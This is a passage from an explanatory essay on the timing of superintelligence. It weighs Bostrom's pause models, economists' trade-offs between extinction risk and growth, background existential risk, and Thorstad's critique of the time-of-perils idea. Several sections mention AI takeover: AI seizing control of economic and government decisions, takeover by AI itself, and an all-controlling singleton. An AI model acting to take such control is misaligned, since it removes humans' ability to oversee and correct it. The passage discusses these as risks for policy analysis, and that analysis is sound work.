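At a 20% risk, the pause would stay at 1.3 years even if death were nearly abolished, unless people also became more patient. The death rate matters less here than in the simple formula because safety research slows down early and because discounting makes people impatient even if they are in no danger of dying.

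Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could change the answer, though critics complain that he neglects it. If people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, launching in 50 years might make sense, because the wait would harm living people no more than a ten-year wait does now. He models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In reply to readers, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving the dead for later revival would justify a longer wait, but added that the medicine has advanced slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. Those are reasons to use a low probability, but the paper's main tables in effect use zero.

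Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule based on test results. In this version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the pause by two years, because systems that keep passing can launch early.

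### How a pause can backfire

In all these models, someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that real attempts to change it could do harm.

Several of them begin with bad timing. If governments pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, their later warnings will carry less weight. Other failures come from poor design. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real danger. A pause in one country might move the work to less careful developers, and an exemption for national security might move it into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability. (In Gan's plan for a one-year pause, the same growth in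 computing power helps safety research.)

A campaign for a pause could also backfire by alerting governments to AI's strategic importance and intensifying the race, turning some supporters violent, or pushing AI companies to unite against safety researchers. Bostrom also lists secret projects and the disputes over cheating, economic slump and drift toward totalitarian rule described earlier. A pause would prolong the dangers of existing AI and of everything else that better AI might have helped control.

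Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off the plunge into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group will have reasons to wait a little longer. wolajacy suggests that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause a slump that would make it hard to restart. But wolajacy also expects computing to keep getting cheaper, which would make a later restart easier, so the slump is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent one.

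Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and they can't simply be added up, because a pause too weak to stop secret projects is unlikely to end AI development forever. Some of the harms come from campaigning for a pause, whether or not one happens. He notes that campaigning might also do good, for example by raising money for safety research.

The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom thinks the safest version is for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since that needs no new powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A national moratorium can last longer but carries more danger of militarization and abuse of power. A worldwide ban could avoid military exemptions but is the most likely to become permanent. As a middle option, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training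 runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### Who bears the risk

Average life expectancy hides large differences between people. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch in the 20% example. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects people to have with superintelligence, so a few years' delay takes almost nothing off their life expectancy and makes the launch safer. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date. He argues that the best date moves earlier still if society gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

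On an opposing view, a life is more or less complete at 70, so the old have little to gain from a launch and the young have a lot to lose. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time.

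His averages also assume everybody gets the treatment. Suppose only one person in ten does, and AI risk is 20%. Average life expectancy still rises from 40 years to 141, but for the nine in ten who go untreated it falls from 40 to 32, because they bear the AI risk without getting the benefit.

A related objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the now-or-never rule, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the second option produces extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. Both points are reasonable, but the second option also leaves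 survivors who can have children, which counts against the gamble.

### Whether the world goes on

Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and the mortality baseline is weakest at accounting for this. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived out a long and happy life, Bostrom's life-expectancy models would show no loss, because nobody would die any sooner, while a model of existential risk would show a total loss. Ordinary death, by contrast, is the largest factor in his models but adds nothing to the risk of extinction.

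Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people who are already alive. He expects their wishes roughly to cancel out, since an old person may accept delay for a grandchild's sake and a young person may want speed for a grandparent's. Häggström objects that this leaves out people who, like him, care about future generations. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, since surgeons normally need the patient's permission.

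In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that philosophers learn something by working out each part's consequences separately. He also doubted that societies care much about the distant future, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. But his models assume indifference to extinction, which is different from caring less about future people.

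Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can change the advice. In the 20% example, with Bostrom's own death rate, waiting ten years instead of eight months reduces life expectancy by 9%, from 1,121 years to 1,023, but it also reduces the risk that AI kills everyone from 18.6% to 7%. A person willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity safer would wait more than a decade. If the death rate were closer to 0.8%, they would give up almost nothing, because waiting about ten years is already close to the best choice for the living. Bostrom planned to work out the best timing for humanity's survival as well, but he left it for later and says he may never do it.

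## Is standing still safe in economic models?

Several economists have calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In some of their models, risk comes only from developing new technology, so a society that stops developing it is poorer than it could be but faces no extinction risk. Other models include the danger from existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, and in these a society that stops developing new technology will eventually destroy itself. Economists who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether to build it.

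### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to use AI. While AI runs, consumption grows quickly, but every year carries some risk of extinction. When the planner switches AI off, people keep the wealth they have gained and face no further risk of extinction.

Let u(c) be the wellbeing that people get from consumption c, g the growth rate with AI, and δ the yearly extinction risk from AI. After T years, expected wellbeing is exp(−δT) × u(c₀ exp(gT)), where c₀ is consumption today. Setting the derivative to zero shows when to stop:

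u(c)/[c u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. The planner should stop AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner should then run AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the planner should stop after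 four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

As Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* explains, Jones makes an important exception: people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. A second lifetime may be worth as much as the first, even to someone so rich that a second fortune would add little. Suppose people discount the future at 1% a year and have a 1% yearly chance of dying. If AI halved their death rate and changed nothing else, the value of their remaining lives would rise by a third, and they could accept up to a 25% risk of extinction. Bostrom's 97% limit comes from the same tradeoff between extinction risk and longer life, but with a much larger gain in lifespan.

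Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model allows for economic growth without AI. In it, people who forgo AI still get richer, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. The extension also allows for a pause to work on safety.

Jones later studied spending on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If Americans value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spending may not reduce the risk by that much, but Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if future generations are given no weight. This conclusion depends much less on the counterfactual baseline, because safety research can lower AI risk without delaying AI.

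### The danger of staying put

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that research on this trade-off treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, further progress can lower the total risk.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels, and the chance of surviving is exp(−cumulative risk). Advancing technology faster doesn't change the hazard at each level, but it reduces the time humanity spends there.

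Suppose today's technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, the next generation carries 0.3%, and the one after that ends the danger. At normal speed, each of the two dangerous generations lasts 50 years. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe at three speeds.

| Period | Stop at today's technology | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 years | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
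| First 100 years | 9.5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| First 1,000 years | 63% | 18% | 9.5% |
| All time | 100% | 18% | 9.5% |

Doubling the speed nearly halves the total risk, but it also nearly doubles the risk in the first 50 years. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes could therefore reasonably prefer to slow down, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their slides. Over the first century, stopping is no more dangerous than doubling the speed, and it takes 200 years to become as dangerous as normal progress.

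Speed helps only if humanity reaches the safe generation. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if today's hazard is high, humanity can have a long future only if it is living through a time of perils, a dangerous period that leads to a much safer one.

A commenter on the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails if the peak of risk is high enough. Suppose the next generation of technology has a hazard of 3% a year instead of 0.3%. If humanity is going to develop it regardless, speed becomes more valuable, because doubling it raises the chance of survival from 21% to 46%. But standing still would then be safer than double speed for 775 years, which leaves a long time to look for a less dangerous route. The commenter's doubt therefore supports considering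 a stop before the peak, but it doesn't support crossing the peak slowly.

### Why richer societies might buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the danger to fall. As countries industrialize, they often tolerate pollution at first and pay to clean it up once they are richer. Economists call this rise and fall in pollution a Kuznets curve. Existential risk might follow the same path, because as people get richer, they lose less wellbeing by giving up some consumption and have a more valuable future to protect.

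In the model, A is the most that people could consume with their technology, and x is the share that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic monitoring or banning a risky industrial process. The hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

where α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles what people can consume and they consume all of it, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was, x falls by half and the hazard falls by half as well.

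In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through the example using a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. Their planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so the result doesn't depend on special concern for distant generations. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

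This gain is small because the time of perils in the example is very long. The formula implies that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years. AI that produced the ten-year jump would therefore lower humanity's chance of survival if it carried more than a 1.1% risk of extinction. But AI that ended all the later danger at once would be better than never building AI, as long as its own extinction risk was below 35%.

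Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1. Below that, people keep gaining so much from extra consumption that they never give up enough of it for protection. Rapidly diminishing returns to consumption lead Jones's planner to switch AI off early, but here they make growth safer because rich people spend more on protection.

### Does consumption or technology cause the risk?

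Aschenbrenner alone had proposed an earlier version of the model in 2020, in which the hazard rose with consumption and fell with the production of "safety goods". The philosopher David Thorstad considered it the best argument for a time of perils but did not accept it. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, he objected that the growth of technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Consuming less can reduce pollution, but people would still know how to engineer a virus.

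Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this criticism doesn't undermine their current model, where technology now raises the hazard directly, even if consumption doesn't rise. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it. But they still assume that β is greater than α, so that people can lower the hazard by giving up the extra consumption that new technology allows. If β were only 0.5 in their example, doubling A and halving x would raise the hazard by 41%. They accept that if β is no greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. They don't measure either number for engineered disease or AI, so Thorstad's doubt about whether wealth can buy enough safety remains.

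### When speed makes the danger worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample shows how faster progress can be fatal. Suppose the hazard is A × x, where x now measures how poorly protected the world is. Protection improves over the years at a pace that new technology doesn't affect, so that after t years

x = 1/(1 + t)².

If technology stays where it is, with A equal to 1, cumulative risk is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving indefinitely. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance falls to 14%. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, catastrophe is certain. Standing still is the safest choice here because the danger stops growing and protection catches up with it.

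Binder similarly assumes in his formula that AI risk falls with each year of waiting. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, by contrast, safety improves only when technology does. Much of the disagreement over delay therefore depends on whether researchers, inspectors and diplomats can make the world safer while the dangerous technology stands still.

Faster progress can also add to transition risk if experiments are more dangerous when people run several at once. If each experiment's risk is fixed, speed makes no difference. Humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Jones assumes this kind of risk, so in his models the total depends on where development stops, not how quickly it gets there.

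Good policy can offset some of that increase. Testing wastewater for new viruses, for example, protects against accidents at many laboratories, so it can be cheaper to guard against several experiments together than one after another. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this doesn't apply to safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself, and that their model probably overstates the saving.

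The latest version of their paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. They add, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business publication 2PM, that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM infers that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilization more likely. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be positive but lower than today's.

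Suppose state risk contributes 0.05 to cumulative risk at today's speed and transition risk contributes 0.20. Suppose also that the yearly transition hazard rises with the square of the speed. Halving the speed then doubles the state risk to 0.10 and halves the transition risk to 0.10, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Doubling the speed raises the total to 0.425. In this example, half of today's speed is safest, although stopping would eventually be fatal.

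### Is faster AI a balanced acceleration?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard arrives earlier by the same amount. *Faster, please!* uses their work to argue that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The result supports that conclusion only if faster AI brings forward the protections against every danger along with the dangers.

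AI may come closer to this than most technologies, because it can help with research in almost any field. A system that helps people design viruses faster can also help them design vaccines faster, and the wealth it creates could pay for both. AI could also do some research on its own safety. But clinical trials, legislation and arms control talks depend on human institutions that may not move much faster. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study expected strong safeguards to remove most of the epidemic risk that language models add. If the models arrive before the safeguards, AI progress is unbalanced in the way the counterexample describes.

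Slowing AI alone also differs from slowing all technology equally. The proof that stagnation makes catastrophe certain assumes that all technology stops forever. Under the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, research on vaccines and other medicines would continue, so the background hazard might keep falling. A temporary pause adds only the risk during the delay, which is about 1% over ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year.

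Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies, and their model treats bans on dangerous processes as one way to increase safety. They support measures that are sufficiently targeted and do little harm to technological progress in general. A pause in AI might qualify if AI is unusually dangerous, but not if most future progress in other fields depends on AI. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* also accepts that standing still has its own dangers, but leaves open whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or shut AI development down.

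### One year without science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy applies this kind of reasoning to a pause in science. He compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. He considers only biological danger, partly because companies rather than universities now drive progress in AI. He assumes that science will eventually let small groups engineer much deadlier viruses. A one-year pause would delay that moment, but would also leave later generations slightly poorer and less healthy.

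Clancy estimates that a year of science raises people's lifetime wellbeing by 0.125% through higher incomes and 0.261% through longer lives, or 0.386% in total. In his simplest illustration, a parent cares equally about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of danger puts both lives at risk, because if the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. Only the grandchild benefits from the science, since discoveries take decades to spread. Pausing science for a year is therefore worthwhile if the danger raises the yearly death rate by more than half that total, or about 0.2%.

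In the full model that Clancy prefers, the limit is 0.12%. He calculates from the existential risk tournament's forecasts that the new danger would raise the death rate by 0.002% to 0.04% a year, at most a third of the limit. So if civilization is sure to survive, science should continue, whichever group of forecasters is right.

The answer can change when Clancy includes the end of civilization. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. One version of the model favours a pause if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present wellbeing using the experts' figure, or something like 14,000 years using the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who trusts the experts and expects humanity to last for millennia should reach the opposite conclusion and favour a pause.

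The forecasts may also contain a time of perils, in which risk rises and then falls. From the experts' answers, Clancy calculates that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity is 0.18% until 2030, 0.35% from then until 2050, and 0.05% for the rest of the century. Faster science would shorten the dangerous period if scientific progress causes the later fall, but it would mainly bring the danger forward if the fall comes from governments slowly learning to control laboratories. So few biology experts contributed that the numbers are too noisy to support much more than this.

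### Adding background risk to the trade-off

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, return to Jones's question with a baseline that has no existential risk. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year forever. If AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and government, growth rises to as much as 40% a year. They think growth this fast requires a takeover because human decisions would otherwise hold it back. The takeover may turn out well or end in extinction.

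With a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after the takeover, they find that a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner should build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. With log utility, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%. Even then, if society were going to build AI anyway, it should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk.

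The 0.28% figure also depends on how much people already gain from being alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be worth living. With a risk aversion of 1.5, present wellbeing is already 99.5% of the highest level possible, so even unlimited wealth can add very little. These numbers also make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use about four years instead, based on economists' estimates of how much people value their lives. With that value and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk is 21%.

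Growiec and Prettner point out that a constant background hazard works like a higher discount rate if AI does not affect it. They add that AI could lower this hazard, for example by helping to develop new vaccines, or raise it by helping people design pathogens. They doubt that lowering it would matter much. By their estimate, natural disasters, nuclear weapons and engineered disease leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least several thousand years, while AI that might be misaligned would probably reduce it to decades.

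Other estimates of background risk would make more difference. The table shows the recalculated acceptable AI risk, assuming that a successful launch ends all background risk.

| Background risk per century | Risk aversion 1.5, year of life worth 430 years' consumption | Risk aversion 1.5, year of life worth 4 years' consumption | Log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 21% | 45% |
| One in fifteen | 2.5% | 23% | 47% |
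| 50% | 19% | 37% | 56% |

In the first column, replacing a safe baseline with Alexander's multiplies the acceptable AI risk by nearly 70. In the log utility column, it adds only 11 percentage points to an already high limit. Background risk matters most for people who expect little benefit from extra wealth, because survival is almost the only thing AI can offer them. These limits all come from comparing building AI now with never building it, not with waiting.

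## How much of the background risk would advanced AI remove?

Binder's formula treats a successful AI launch as ending every other danger to humanity. If a successful launch would prevent engineered pandemics but leave the risk of nuclear war unchanged, the risk of nuclear war is no reason to launch, because people would face it either way. If λ₀ is the hazard before the launch and λ₁ is the residual risk, meaning the hazard that remains after a successful launch, only the reduction λ₀ − λ₁ counts in AI's favour.

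### Acceptable AI risk when some danger remains

Any constant residual risk above zero will eventually destroy humanity, so we can't aim for permanent safety as Binder does. We can instead maximize the expected number of years that humanity survives, which is 1/λ at a constant hazard λ. If AI risk is r, launching now gives an expected (1 − r)/λ₁ years. For each year of waiting, humanity gains the year itself, gains γr/λ₁ years because the launch is safer, and loses λ₀(1 − r)/λ₁ years because a catastrophe may come first. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss. Multiplying everything by λ₁ gives

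λ₁ + γr = λ₀(1 − r),

and solving for r gives the acceptable AI risk:

r* = (λ₀ − λ₁)/(λ₀ + γ).

If λ₁ is zero, this is Binder's formula. Bostrom's rule for the best launch date gives the same expression when extinction hazards replace his death rates.

The Stern Review of climate economics used a human extinction risk of 0.1% a year, according to the forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*. With that as the background hazard and safety progress of 10% a year, acceptable AI risk is about 1% if AI removes the whole hazard and about 0.5% if it removes half. The table adds the two baselines from Alexander and Ord.

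| Share of hazard that AI removes | 50% per century | 0.1% a year | One in fifteen per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0.69% |
| Half | 3.2% | 0.50% | 0.34% |
| A tenth | 0.65% | 0.10% | 0.07% |

Someone who believes Alexander's 50% estimate but thinks AI would remove only a tenth of that risk should accept about the same AI risk as someone who uses the much lower baseline and expects AI to remove all of it. So an estimate of the background risk is of little use without an estimate of the share AI would remove.

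The size of the background hazard does not affect the choice between launching AI now and never launching it. If r is the risk from launching, and λ₀ and λ₁ are the annual hazards without AI and after a successful launch, then launching now gives an expected (1 − r)/λ₁ years and never launching gives 1/λ₀. Launching is therefore better if r is below 1 − λ₁/λ₀, which is the share of the hazard that AI removes. If AI would remove half of the hazard, launching it is better than never launching it at any AI risk below 50%.

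If λ₁ is greater than λ₀, the acceptable AI risk is negative. Even an AI certain to do what its owners wanted would then shorten humanity's expected survival, so building it could be justified only by other benefits, such as longer or richer lives.

### Would governments use the help?

Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to advise people on the consequences of major decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. All of this depends on people and institutions that may be slow or unwilling to act.

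Forecasts help only if leaders have time to consider them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), researchers at Forethought imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The researchers expect AI to cause an acceleration of roughly this size. They think AI advisers might help significantly, but human thinking and official timetables would still limit the quality of decisions.

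Leaders may also ignore good advice. Bostrom concedes that safety tests have value only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. The nuclear experts in Williams and colleagues' survey gave even a crisis network for leaders a 15% chance of adoption. A superintelligence might think of better policies, but the obstacle seems to be that governments are unwilling to adopt them.

AI could still remove some causes of war. Two states may fight because each overestimates its own strength, and a forecast that both trusted could correct the mistake. AI could also help inspectors check whether each side was keeping an agreement. But a government that learned it was likely to win might keep the forecast to itself and attack. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) suspects that wars between great powers will be harder for aligned AI to prevent than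 natural disasters, and that AI may make them even harder to prevent by speeding up arms races.

Defence against pathogens looks more promising, because a country can install air filters and virus detectors without its rivals' consent. But new drugs and vaccines may arrive too late, because they have to go through trials and regulators, and a terrorist's pathogen does not. Forethought's researchers expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. They also point out that American regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

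Bernard argues that AI could end the biological danger if defence turns out to be easier than attack, or if AI stops people from using the weapons. Nobody can yet tell whether defence is easier, and stopping people might need more surveillance than voters would tolerate. Suppose AI-designed defences would stop 90% of engineered pandemics if governments installed them everywhere, and there is a 40% chance that governments do so. The formula should then use the expected reduction, which is 36%.

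Before superintelligence arrives, governments can increase the share of background risk that AI would remove. Researchers at Forethought recommend building AI tools for forecasting and negotiation now, and removing rules that needlessly hinder officials from using them. This would help even people who want advanced AI to come later, since slower development gives institutions more time to prepare.

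### How obedient AI could make government worse

An AI that obeys its owners is only as safe as they are. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superintelligence is dangerous mainly because it would give people power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also worries that alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, some of the work counted as safety progress in the models lowers AI risk but raises the residual risk.

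A coup is one way the residual risk could rise. Coups have always needed people to carry them out, and those people can refuse. The attempt to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader with an army or police force of obedient AI systems would not have to fear refusal. Forethought's researchers count "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence among the main challenges of the period, alongside takeover by AI itself. Bostrom also fears coups, but as a side effect of a pause that exempts the military, because secret military projects would be less open to democratic control. A coup is therefore a risk both if AI is built quickly and if a pause is done badly.

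Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Rulers today need taxpayers, officials and workers, which gives ordinary people some influence even in dictatorships. That influence would weaken if AI did most of the work, as in the oligarchy that Alexander now fears. AI could also solve the succession problem that Caplan thought had ended past tyrannies, since AI officials need not have secret doubts about the regime.

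Spreading AI widely could make a coup less likely. Forethought's researchers want many parties to have access to the best systems, and want data centres and the supply of chips distributed across democratic countries. But wide access also makes it easier for a small group to design a pathogen or a swarm of armed drones. Strictly limiting a few biological abilities while allowing wide access to everything else might limit both dangers, if developers can separate those abilities from the rest.

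Even protective technologies can add danger. An AI that taught people to deflect asteroids would help against a natural risk that is already very small. But Thorstad (2022) explains in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that Ord and others oppose deflection research because people could also use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth.

The last danger is that AI could make somebody's values permanent. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, suggested that AI police systems could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Such police could also enforce a state religion or a ban on dissent for as long. Stability is an advantage only if the rules are good when they become permanent, and people might have to choose them in a hurry, within a few years.

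An analyst can combine the gains and losses by listing each danger separately. The table starts from Ord's estimates for nuclear war and for the larger causes other than AI. The shares removed and the figure for added danger are invented.

| Danger | Risk per century without AI | Share AI removes | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.33% | 80% | 0.67% |
| Nuclear war | 0.10% | 50% | 0.05% |
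| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 3.33% | 25% | 2.50% |
| Dystopias, nanotechnology and others | 2.00% | 0% | 2.00% |
| Coups, new weapons and fixed values that obedient AI adds | – | – | 1.00% |
| Total | 8.77% | 29% overall | 6.22% |

This AI removes only 29% of the total risk, even though it prevents most engineered pandemics and half of nuclear wars. Preventing nuclear war hardly affects the total because Ord's estimate of that risk is low. With safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable AI risk is about 0.3%, compared with 0.9% if AI removed all the risk. If obedient AI added more than about 3.5 percentage points of risk, instead of the one assumed here, launching it would make humanity less safe.

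The most complete way to remove the other dangers may also add the most risk of misgovernance. *Extinction risk and longtermism* raises the possibility of a benign "singleton", a superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors that could suppress every other existential risk. Caplan's 25% estimate for lasting tyranny under a single world government is useful for testing this trade-off, though he meant a human government over a thousand years. If a singleton ended every danger in the one-in-fifteen baseline but introduced the risk Caplan estimates, the net reduction in hazard would be about 58%, and acceptable AI risk would be 0.4%. Someone who expects the singleton to be wiser than any government would use a much lower estimate, but has to explain how its builders would make it wiser.

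### If the danger never ends

It seems obvious that a higher risk of extinction makes it more important to reduce that risk. Thorstad disputes this with a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity's expected future is then worth

v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999.

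Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, because humanity can then expect to see 1/r more centuries, counting this one. The benefit is

fr × v/r = fv,

and r has cancelled out. Halving a 20% risk saves humanity in one case out of ten, but the future it saves is worth only five centuries. Halving a 2% risk saves humanity in one case out of a hundred, for a future worth fifty. Both are worth half a century.

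Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so it might be fairer to compare equal reductions in percentage points. That makes the result more extreme, because removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if it is 2%. The intuition also fails if the world improves over time. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century at a 20% risk, and five times the present century at 2%.

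Advanced AI is supposed to make more than one century safer. If it permanently removed 90% of a 20% risk per century, humanity's expected future would grow from four centuries to 49. The size of this gain depends on how much risk remains. Using yearly hazards, an AI that removes 90% of Alexander's baseline raises humanity's expected survival from about 144 years to 1,440. Removing 90% of the one-in-fifteen baseline raises it from about 1,450 years to 14,500. Alexander's higher baseline justifies accepting an AI risk of 5.8% instead of 0.6%, but the gain in expected survival is only a tenth as large.

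The result is very different if the danger will soon end. Suppose this century is dangerous and every later century carries a 0.1% risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20 centuries if the risk is 20%, and two centuries if it is 2%. Here a high baseline raises the stakes, because survival leads to a long future. The assumption that risk is high now but will soon fall is called the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad shows how much depends on its details. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth for dangerous periods of different lengths, with a 20% risk per century during each period.

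| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

In the later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

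### Is a time of perils ending?

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far or so soon. People who think existential risk is high usually point to the power of technology, which will keep growing. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds the idea too vague to support such a large fall in risk. He calculates that even if all countries united, the largest ones would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect, so their reason to prevent extinction would grow by no more than that. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but he doubts that a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also rejects the argument that richer societies will buy enough safety.

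In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, which is that AI will end the time of perils, because the subject is too large for one paper. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper called this a straw man, arguing that AI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. Another replied that the idea of an aligned AI that fixes everything forever is popular in a few subcultures but far from proven. Thorstad's model shows how much anyone who relies on a high baseline needs AI to end the danger, but because it leaves AI out, it doesn't show that AI would fail to do so.

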